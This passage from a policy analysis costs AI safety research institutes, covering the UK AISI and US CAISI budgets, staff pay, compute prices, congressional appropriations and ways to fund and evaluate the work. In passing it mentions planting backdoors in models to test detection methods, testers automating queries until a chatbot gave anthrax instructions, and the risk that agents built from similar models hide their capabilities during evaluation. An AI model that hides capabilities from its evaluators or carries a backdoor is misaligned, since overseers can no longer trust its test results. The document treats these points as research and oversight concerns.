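Another check is to divide the new money by the number of extra reports CAISI would publish. That comes to $4 million each for the four extra reports in 2027 and about $2.3 million each for the seven in 2029. Both figures are too high if much of the new money pays for tests that CAISI never publishes, but an appropriator could still ask about them.

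### Pay in government and in companies

| Employer and level | Annual pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, lowest technical level | £65,000 to £75,000 | $87,000 to $100,000 |
| AISI, middle level | £105,000 to £115,000 | $141,000 to $154,000 |
| AISI, highest level | £145,000 | $194,000 |
| CAISI, most new posts | $143,913 | $143,913 |
| CAISI, ten senior posts | $169,279 | $169,279 |
| AI company, senior researcher | $500,000 to $1 million | $500,000 to $1 million |

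The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement of September 2026. The institute pays more than the ordinary civil service scale by adding a technical allowance, which makes up nearly half of the top salary. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, so the allowance costs the institute less than an equal rise in base salary would.

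The company range is a rough figure from The Counterfactual, a blog that campaigns for AI regulation. The gap can be much wider for the people an institute most wants to hire. The Indian Express reports that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages.

Since governments can't match those offers, they recruit people who want the work. AISI advertises early access to unreleased models, ample computing power, and freedom from pressure to build products. This appeals to some excellent researchers, but usually only for a few years. FedScoop reports that Kratsios told Congress CAISI should attract people for "tours of duty". Cost estimates therefore have to allow for constant recruitment.

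Security clearance narrows the choice further. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can employ technical staff of almost any nationality, but the main clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. A foreign expert may be able to start open research quickly but be unable to work on classified tests.

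### An institute of 200 technical staff

The following budget is for an institute with the 200 technical staff listed above and a programme of outside grants. It allows $250,000 for each technical employee, including benefits and payroll taxes. NIST's figure for pay and benefits is about $203,000, so the higher allowance leaves room for more senior people or better pay. The other assumptions are rough, but readers can substitute their own.

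| Cost before computing | Basis | $ million per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 200 at $250,000 | 50 |
| Policy, security, grants and office staff | 80 at $150,000 | 12 |
| Outside experts, contracts and model access | About NIST's rate for research contracts | 24 |
| Offices, secure rooms, travel and ordinary IT | 280 people at $50,000 | 14 |
| Outside grants | 60 at $600,000 | 36 |
| **Total** | | **136** |

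The number and size of the grants are based on those of the Alignment Project. According to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Project also gives researchers mentoring by AISI's scientists and access to computing, so its average grant may leave out part of the cost.

Computing is priced by the chip-hour. In 2025 cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At $3 an hour, a chip that runs all year costs

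8,760 hours × $3 = $26,280

| Level | Chips running all year | Computing, $ million | Annual total, $ million | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing finished models | 500 | 13 | 149 | Technical staff, 34% |
| Retraining and studying large models | 2,000 | 53 | 189 | Computing, 28% |
| Training new models | 20,000 | 526 | 662 | Computing, 79% |

With 500 chips, the institute could test models and run small experiments on their inner workings. With 2,000, it could retrain large open models many times, for example to plant a backdoor and see which methods find it. With 20,000, it could train its own models from scratch using unusual designs, though it would still have far fewer chips than the leading companies, which have hundreds of thousands.

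Computing costs more than technical pay above about 1,900 chips. Below that number, a dispute about the budget is mostly about people. Tripling spending on technical staff, which would bring their pay close to what companies offer, would raise the institute's total budget by only 15% at the highest level but by two-thirds at the lowest.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports having "100+" technical staff, so its £60 million budget comes to about $800,000 for each of them, which falls between the first two levels. If all of them earned the top salary, they would cost about £19 million with pensions and payroll tax, less than a third of the budget. AISI doesn't publish how it divides the rest. The UK government has also promised AISI dedicated access to public computing, so the budget may not include all the computing it uses.

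The example also helps show what CAISI could do with the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte wants for it. Without grants, the example institute would cost $113 million at the lowest level of computing, or $565,000 per technical employee. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about 175 technical staff. CAISI is far smaller now. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has around 30 people. Even the 34 posts in the request would therefore roughly double its size.

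### A growth path

An institute that starts from nothing can't spend $189 million in its first year. Suppose it recruits 60 technical people a year and a fifth of the staff leave annually. It would have 60, 108, 146, 177 and 202 technical staff in its first five years. Recruitment would fall from 60 to 40 a year once it reached full size, a much gentler drop than the one that followed the NIH doubling.

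| Year | Technical staff | Staff and running costs | Grants | Computing | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 12 | 26 | 68 |
| 2 | 108 | 54 | 18 | 53 | 125 |
| 3 | 146 | 73 | 24 | 53 | 150 |
| 4 | 177 | 89 | 30 | 53 | 172 |
| 5 | 202 | 101 | 36 | 53 | 190 |

The five years cost about $705 million, $240 million less than five years at the full rate. Computing reaches its planned level in the second year because the institute can rent chips faster than it can recruit. If all first-year staff started late enough to leave a quarter of their pay unspent, as NIST assumes, the first year would cost another $4 million to $5 million less.

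The institute's growth depends heavily on how long people stay. If tours of duty were short and 40% of the staff left each year, recruiting 60 people a year would never take the institute past 150. It would have to recruit 80 a year just to keep 200. Better pay might therefore cost less than it seems to, because if people stayed longer, senior staff would spend less time interviewing and training replacements.

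Temporary money makes such a path risky. Transformer reports that CAISI has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. The loan raises this year's funding to about $15 million, but when it runs out, CAISI will need other money to pay anyone it hired with the loan.

### How many researchers there are

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted roughly 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. For 2026, The Counterfactual gives "a few thousand people" working on AI risk. That is a loose estimate with no stated definition, so comparing the two figures doesn't reliably show how much the field grew. Both probably leave out many academics who work on robustness or security but don't call it AI safety.

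By McAleese's count, a 200-person institute would need staff equal to a third of the technical field. If the field grew by a quarter in a year, it would gain about 150 people, and companies, universities and other governments would also want to hire them. The institute would have to train people from neighbouring subjects or hire experienced researchers away from work that may be just as useful.

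The Counterfactual concludes that research can't absorb billions of dollars, and recommends spending on media campaigns and lobbying instead. But some of its own evidence suggests a higher limit. It quotes a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who said that his team had tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, with about the same impact per dollar. He was judging his own organisation's grants, and most of the results aren't in yet, but his account suggests that researchers could have used more money if there had been more people to assess proposals. The charity's technical safety team gave out $140 million in a year with three investigators, or about $47 million each.

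Applications give better evidence, especially when the funder publishes how many passed each stage. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About 7% of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted won a grant. Funding the whole shortlist at the same average grant size would have cost about £45 million instead of £27 million. The shortlist is a safer guide to capacity than the total number of applications, because the other roughly 700 proposals may have been weak or irrelevant. Some of the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out probably had serious faults too.

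The Project began with about £15 million, and other funders later added £12 million. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, and the added money nearly doubled that number. An earlier AISI programme had over 300 applicants for 20 grants of up to £200,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Neither programme seems to have been short of applicants.

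Many of the Alignment Project's researchers come from outside AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems, and a Stanford team is studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A count of existing safety researchers would have missed most of these newcomers. Grants can bring them in within months, whereas an institute has to persuade them to leave their jobs.

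Awarding grants takes staff time as well as money. If two people each spent half a day on every one of 800 applications, the first reading alone would take 800 working days, or nearly four years of one person's time. The $40 million fellowship that Kraprayoon proposes would employ some researchers for fixed terms to do this work, and would give doctoral students and postdocs computing resources and placements in government laboratories. He doesn't say how many fellows it would support. If half the money went on grants and each fellow cost $150,000, the rest would support about 130 people, a substantial addition to a field of 600.

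### When the money becomes higher pay

The economist Austan Goolsbee showed why more money may not buy proportionately more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), he compared American scientists' earnings with changes in federal research spending. Most research money goes on pay, and training more scientists takes years, so part of any increase in government spending raises the pay of people who already do research. Goolsbee found the effect strongest in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. On that basis, $10 million of new money would buy what an analyst had expected from about $7 million.

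Higher pay eventually draws more people into a field, so it isn't entirely wasted. Moretti and colleagues found that companies hired more researchers when defence funding rose. The waste is greatest when a budget grows faster than new researchers can be trained.

It is unclear how far Goolsbee's result applies to AI. A 200-person institute would hardly affect pay across an industry that already offers millions, though it might bid up pay for the few people who can run a particular kind of test. Government pay scales also limit the effect. CAISI can't offer its new senior staff much more than $169,279, so if it can't fill the posts, the extra money will go unspent. Outside grants could raise pay more, unless the funder caps salaries.

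### When AI does the research

The shortage of people matters less if AI systems can do much of the work, and AISI has begun to automate some of its own. The Indian Express reports that AISI's testers used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of questions until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would usually need 20 hours. The September job advertisement is for people to build more automated attacks, including ones run by language models.

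In November 2026 AISI wrote to the British government about the accelerating trend of AI companies using AI to build their next models. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", AISI wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter is about building more capable models, but the AI agents used for that can also write code, run experiments and analyse results for safety researchers.

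Automation can lower the cost of each test and still raise the budget. Suppose a researcher costs $5,000 a week. A test that takes four weeks of the researcher's time and $5,000 of computing then costs $25,000. With AI agents, the same test takes one week of the researcher's time and $15,000 of computing, so it costs $20,000.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one test | $25,000 | $20,000 |
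| Tests per researcher in 50 weeks | 12.5 | 50 |
| Annual computing per researcher | $62,500 | $750,000 |
| Annual total per researcher | $312,500 | $1,000,000 |

Each test costs a fifth less, but an institute that keeps all its researchers busy needs more than three times as much money. Three-quarters of the budget now goes on computing, so a small field could use far more money than one would expect from its headcount. An institute that needs only the original number of tests could save money by employing fewer people, but the number needed seems unlikely to stay the same while companies use the same tools to release models faster.

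Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is an early sign of the change. Its model credits are worth up to £200 million. Even at half that value, they would match the public money from HM Treasury, so model use could cost as much as everything else in the laboratory.

The supply of researchers still limits work whose results a person must judge. An agent can run a thousand experiments overnight, but a researcher has to decide whether they answered the right question, and a government can't restrict a model on another model's recommendation alone. Human checking is especially important when agents study whether models hide their capabilities, since an agent built from a similar model may do the same. More staff and computing also won't give researchers access to what companies withhold. According to The Indian Express, AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their best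 models.

Agents will probably do the same work more cheaply next year, so a finance ministry might prefer to wait. Waiting makes sense for work nobody needs yet, but models that are about to go on sale need testing now. Waiting would also leave the government without experienced staff to direct the agents. A sensible compromise is to hire the core staff now and keep part of the computing budget uncommitted until the work requires it.

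### How a costed budget goes wrong

Agencies can most easily estimate the cost of work they already do. DSIT set AISI's budget at £60 million a year to maintain current operations, and NIST's request would mostly pay for more testing and reports from CAISI. Both amounts are based on real costs, but neither shows what a government would need if companies released twice as many models, or if the most important problem were one that no current team studies. Someone outside the agency should therefore write, or at least review, the list of work.

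A detailed costing can also hide a total that officials chose first. NIST wants exactly $73 million for its AI work in 2027. Existing activities would cost $56.947 million, which leaves $16.053 million for CAISI's increase. NIST's requests for quantum science and biotechnology are also in whole millions, so officials probably set the totals and then chose posts and purchases to fit them. This is normal in government, but if so, the 34 posts reflect what the money would buy rather than how many people CAISI needs. An appropriator could ask NIST which posts and purchases it would have listed if the total had been $10 million higher or lower.

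An agency's list of funding needs tends to grow when it has no budget ceiling, as the National Cancer Institute's professional judgment budget shows. Requests for free computing grow for the same reason. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that Britain's Sovereign AI Fund received over 200 applications from start-ups in three months, asking for more than 67 million chip-hours in total. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $200 million, or $1 million per applicant. The demand is real, but applicants who pay nothing have little reason to ask for less. A funder could charge them a small part of the price, or give each one enough for a trial and release the rest after seeing the results.

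Computing prices can change enough to make even an honest estimate wrong before the money arrives. Renting an H100 cost as much as $8 an hour during the shortage of 2023 and between $2 and $4 two years later, which is about as long as an American budget takes from first draft to appropriation. In the example above, a change of $1 an hour would alter the middle budget by $18 million and the highest by $175 million, more than three times the pay of all 200 technical staff. The hourly price is also an imperfect measure, because newer chips do more work in an hour, and testing an agent that runs for days takes far more computing than checking a chatbot's answers. A request should therefore include the amount of computing needed, the price assumed, what the institute will do with the savings if prices fall, and which experiments it will drop if they rise.

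## Getting the money enacted and judging what it bought

Even if a request is well costed, Congress may authorize the programme and never fund it, or fund it so late in the year that the agency has little time to hire. In early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year, Congress had not settled CAISI's budget.

### CAISI's budget in Congress

By July, at least five annual sums for CAISI were in circulation.

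| Sum per year | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Available to spend |
| About $15 million | The same, plus half of a two-year federal loan | Available, but CAISI may have to repay the loan |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed authorization |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 | Request |
| $100 million | Representative Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |

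Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research in fiscal 2026 and "up to" $10 million of that on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI may also have to repay all of its $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, whose managers have given priority to full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Full repayment would equal the maximum CAISI can receive from the fiscal 2026 appropriation.

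H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make CAISI permanent in law. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in late June. Obernolte's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would have replaced $20 million with $100 million. He called the lower figure "insufficient" but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

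Transformer gives another explanation, based on two unnamed sources. A House rule stops a bill from allocating more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that ceiling was $20 million. The sources say the rule blocked larger sums before anyone formally introduced them, which doesn't match the committee's record of an amendment offered and withdrawn. But the rule would explain why the chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and still warned against endangering the bill's progress. If the sources are right about the ceiling, $20 million was the most the sponsors could ask for, and officials can't use it to estimate what the work would cost.

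The committee also expanded CAISI's duties by voice vote to include standards for AI agents, research on interpretability, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. It added no money or staff for this work, and Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have lifted a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

The President's $27 million for CAISI is more than the $20 million in H.R. 9363. (Gates and Szakal give $28 million, probably because they credit CAISI with the entire $17 million increase for AI at NIST.) If Congress passed the bill unchanged, members who wanted to hold CAISI's budget down could argue that the law allowed no more than that $20 million. The House can waive its rule against exceeding an authorization, but supporters of a larger CAISI would do better to raise the bill's figure first.

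The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), by 32 votes to 28 in May. The bill would put $1 billion into the NIST account that pays for CAISI, compared with the $729 million the President requested. However, $275 million of that is for local projects chosen by members of Congress. The remaining $725 million is $119 million less than NIST's laboratories received in fiscal 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The bill does not specify an amount for CAISI, but if CAISI's $16 million increase came out of the $725 million, the other laboratory programmes would lose about $135 million.

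The Senate's draft, published in November, would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The House bill would give it $1.3 billion, or a little over $1.0 billion without the local projects. The Senate draft's summary does not single out CAISI either.

Neither bill was close to becoming law. By late October the House had passed three of the twelve appropriations bills, not including the one for NIST, and the Senate had passed none, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Congress had instead passed a continuing resolution that runs to 11 December. Military Times' *House passes funding bill to avert government shutdown* (2026) reports that the House vote was 370 to 48, partly because neither party wanted a shutdown before the midterm elections. Talks on what should follow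 had stalled by 20 November, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* says another stopgap "appears inevitable", and the White House has suggested that it could run to 31 March.

Under a stopgap, CAISI's funding stays at roughly its 2026 rate unless Congress makes an exception. If the stopgap lasts until the end of March, NIST will have six months of the fiscal year left to fill 34 new posts. The House bill lets NIST keep its research funds until they are spent, so it would not lose the remainder. A full-year stopgap, which Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* lists as one of four possible outcomes, would normally rule out any increase before October 2027.

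H.R. 9363 will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The next Congress may be more generous. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers and that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. But her committee can only authorize money, so supporters also have to persuade the appropriators. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to the appropriators in April to ask for an increase, but did not name a sum.

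### Why authorized sums go unpaid

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years. Congress has paid far less.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF, $ billion | Appropriated, $ billion | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 49% |
| 2027 | 18.9 | 7.0 (House bill) or 8.8 (Senate draft) | 37% or 47% |

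Over the first four years, NSF received about $25 billion less than the Act authorized, and its budget fell while the authorized amount rose. The House bill would cut NSF's budget by another 20%, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

Appropriators, unlike the members who write an authorization, have to take the money from something else. Raising NSF from the Senate's $8.8 billion to $18.9 billion would take $10.1 billion from other programmes in an $81.1 billion bill, nearly as much as the bill provides for the FBI. Caps on total spending made such a transfer even harder in 2024 and 2025. In July 2025, Senate appropriators were still discussing how to achieve the Act's targets, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Congress then cut NSF by nearly 4%.

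The same Act also appropriated $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, so chip companies could plan factories around the law, while universities had only a target. Advocates of AI trustworthiness research should ask for an appropriation in the same bill whenever they ask for an authorization. An authorization alone can still be useful. H.R. 9363, for example, would make CAISI harder to abolish, which may help it recruit even at $20 million.

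### Britain and Australia

AISI has had an easier time getting funded. One settlement gave it a planned budget to 2029-30, and ministers added £120 million in October without waiting for a separate bill. Its managers can offer researchers three-year posts with some confidence, while managers at CAISI don't know what their budget will be in January.

A drawback of the British system is that much of the argument about the sum takes place in private. In the United States, Obernolte had to admit publicly that he couldn't justify $100 million, and anyone can now press NIST for a better estimate. A British chancellor can double an institute's budget without publishing the costing, and a later chancellor can cut that budget just as quietly.

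In Australia the debate started from a much smaller base, about A$7.5 million a year if the AI Safety Institute's A$29.9 million covers four years. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, a May 2026 opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, proposed strengthening the institute for "no more than $100 million a year". It argued that this would be a negligible share of a A$735 billion national budget and could make Australia a leader in a growing industry. It also cited Anthropic's Mythos as a warning about cybersecurity and scams.

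Almost any research programme is tiny beside a national budget, so the comparison shows that Australia can afford the institute but not that the institute could use the money. A$100 million is about thirteen times the present annual sum. It is also roughly US$67 million, about what the example institute in the previous section would spend in its first year with 60 technical staff. That makes it a plausible limit for a serious national institute, though a new one would probably need several years to grow enough to spend it.

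### Ways to spend the money

Once the money arrives, an agency can spend it through its own staff or through several kinds of outside funding. They suit different work.

| Method | When it suits | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | Urgent tests, secret information, unreleased models | Good staff leave, or politicians suppress results |
| University grants | Open questions, theory, training | Slow awards, too little computing, papers nobody uses |
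| Prizes | A clear goal that judges can check cheaply | Teams optimise for the contest; poorer teams stay away |
| DARPA-style contracts | Several rival approaches and a test within a few years | Managers drop slow but promising work; nobody maintains the tools |
| Advance purchase commitments | A product the government can specify but nobody yet sells | The specification becomes outdated, or the supplier fails |
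| Consortium with companies | Work that needs company models or shared standards | Companies steer research towards their own products |

Prizes and purchase commitments shift the risk of failure from the taxpayer to the researcher. A team will compete only if

chance of winning × payment > cost of competing

A team with a one-in-five chance of winning a $5 million prize can justify spending up to $1 million. That is enough to develop a way of detecting backdoors in small models but not to train large ones, so the funder of a prize for work on large models would have to supply computing. The same arithmetic applies to a purchase commitment. If a company thinks it has a 40% chance of building a sufficiently secure data centre system and would spend $15 million trying, the government has to promise more than $37.5 million. A small company may also need money during development, as the failure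 of VaxGen's anthrax vaccine illustrates.

For a research prize, the judging matters as much as the payment. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that organisers had planted in software, and the judges knew where those flaws were. Nobody has a comparable list of correct answers for whether a model will behave well in general, so a prize for "a safe AI system" would be unworkable.

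Kraprayoon favours choosing the funding method according to how mature the technology is. NSF would use fast grants for fundamental work, and the government would offer purchase commitments where it can define milestones, as with secure clusters for training large models. He also suggests flexible contracts called other transactions, which avoid many of the usual procurement rules. Speed would help because a model can be obsolete before an ordinary grant starts.

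His evidence for fast grants is an earlier NSF scheme of small, risky grants, in which "more than 10%" of projects had links to transformative results. That figure means little without the rate for ordinary grants, and it depends on someone's judgment of what counted as transformative. A funder could test whether fast grants do better by giving fast and ordinary grants to similar proposals and comparing the results after a few years.

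A new programme would do best to start with an in-house team and university grants. Once the team has learned which problems are urgent, the programme can design a sensible prize or contract.

### When companies contribute

Cash is the easiest company contribution to handle. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. If OpenAI withdrew, the Project would lose funding for about a dozen of its 60 grants, and the government could replace the money with less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. The funder should keep the donor out of project selection and publish the terms of the gift.

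Credits create more dependence, because researchers who receive free use of one company's models will build their tools around those models and may have to pay full price when the credits run out. A funder can reduce this risk by agreeing the later price at the start and paying for some experiments on rival or openly available models.

Access to unreleased models is the hardest to replace, because only the developer can provide it. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and Transformer notes that companies have no legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. Testers who fear losing access to the next model may soften a report, even if the company has made no threat. A legal right of access would be stronger than an agreement, but a good agreement would cover several releases and let the company correct factual errors. It would also give the company a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to repair a flaw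 before the testers publish, but no right to block publication.

Companies might want a lot in exchange for taking part. In Kraprayoon's consortium, they would keep full rights to sell products based on the research, while the government could use the results for its own purposes. Publicly funded researchers would also work on problems in deploying the companies' products. These terms might well attract companies, but they would pay for some of that work anyway. Rivals outside the consortium might not be able to use the results, which weakens the argument that taxpayers are buying a public good. Kraprayoon mentions a patent pool as an alternative, which would let companies obtain the technology through a single agreement. Free publication would be better still for a method that prevents serious accidents.

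### Measuring results

NIST plans to count published reports, which is a measure of activity. A budget officer needs to know what changed because of them.

The most direct measure is the number of vulnerabilities that testers found and developers fixed. Each one should count only after the testers have repeated their attack on the released model and failed. Transformer reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is favourable evidence for AISI, but the companies chose what to include, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the research in this field.)

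A raw count is also ambiguous, since a fall could mean safer models or weaker testing. One check, borrowed from the way biologists estimate animal populations, is to have two teams search the same model separately:

estimated total = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both

If team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first, but the estimate still gives an official some idea of how many flaws the tests missed.

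The best sign that funding produced a useful research method is that a developer who had no part in the work still uses it a year later. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the wide adoption of NIST's guide to managing AI risk as evidence of the agency's value. Adoption shows that organisations find the guide useful, but not that their systems fail less often.

Replication costs much less than the original research. In the example budget of 60 grants at $600,000 each, repeating five projects at a quarter of their original cost would take $750,000, or about 2% of the grant money. The repeated studies should use a newer model, because a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next.

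A programme that counts the people it trains should also record where they work three years later. It should count someone who joins an AI company's safety team as a success, but should not count researchers who would have entered the field anyway as additions.

Whether the work changed a decision is the hardest thing to measure. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government's export controls took the model offline, yet Transformer concludes that the evaluation had little influence on the outcome. The tests may have been excellent, in which case more money for testing would not have helped. AISI appears to be better connected. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with regulators and the national cyber agency.

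Officials could make this measurable by writing down, before each test, what they would do if the model passed and if it failed. If the two answers are the same, the test won't affect that decision, and the money may do more good elsewhere.

### Official checks

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the oversight that would apply to NIST and NSF. Inspectors general would review grants and contracts, and agencies would have to tell the committee immediately if any programme exceeded its budget by more than 10%. GAO, which audits for Congress, would keep reviewing NSF's large construction projects. In July 2026 GAO also reported on the modernization fund that made CAISI's loan.

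These checks can catch fraud and overruns, but a programme could pass all of them and still produce nothing useful. Judging the science requires people who understand the experiments. The National Research Council's panel on nanotechnology safety made this kind of judgement when it questioned how many projects were really about safety.

H.R. 9363 would order a study closer to what Congress needs, examining whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority and money. The study would be most useful if it compared several annual budgets, say $27 million, $60 million and $100 million, and listed the tests and research each would buy, which would give Obernolte the answer he lacked in June.

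### Too small, too large or mislabelled

A testing budget is probably too small if companies regularly release models before the testers finish. For a grant programme, the best sign of underfunding is a list of proposals that reviewers rated highly but the programme could not fund. New duties without new money, as in H.R. 9363, are another warning sign.

A budget may be too large if rented chips stand idle, if pay rises while the number of researchers doesn't, or if reviewers have to fund proposals they would have rejected a year earlier. Unspent money is a weaker sign than it seems, because an American agency that receives its appropriation in April may have money left in September only because it had no time to hire.

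Reviewers can detect mislabelling by checking the list of projects. If the total for trustworthiness research doubles while the projects and staff stay the same, the agency has probably moved existing work under a new heading. Reviewers can also take a random sample of projects and ask what someone could learn from each about the reliability or security of an AI system. Work that only uses AI to defend a network will usually fail this test.

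### When to expand and when to stop

A workable rule is to let a programme's budget grow by up to 50% a year if it meets two conditions. Independent reviewers must judge the best unfunded work to be about as good as the work already funded, and someone outside the programme must have confirmed or used its results. If CAISI received $27 million in fiscal 2027 and met both conditions every year, its budget could pass $100 million in fiscal 2031. A programme that met only one condition would have its budget raised only to match inflation until the next review.

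A funder should end a line of applied research when it has missed its agreed test twice, and stop using an evaluation once every new model passes it. Doctoral students and other staff would need perhaps a year's funding to finish or move. The funder should review long-term theory later, since two missed tests in three years may be weak evidence about work that could take a decade.

A serious AI incident shouldn't trigger either decision automatically. Reviewers first need to find out whether the programme had tested for that kind of failure. If nobody had the staff or access to look, there is a case for expansion. If the testers looked and missed it, they need a better method before a larger budget. If they warned the developer and nobody acted, more research money won't fix the problem.
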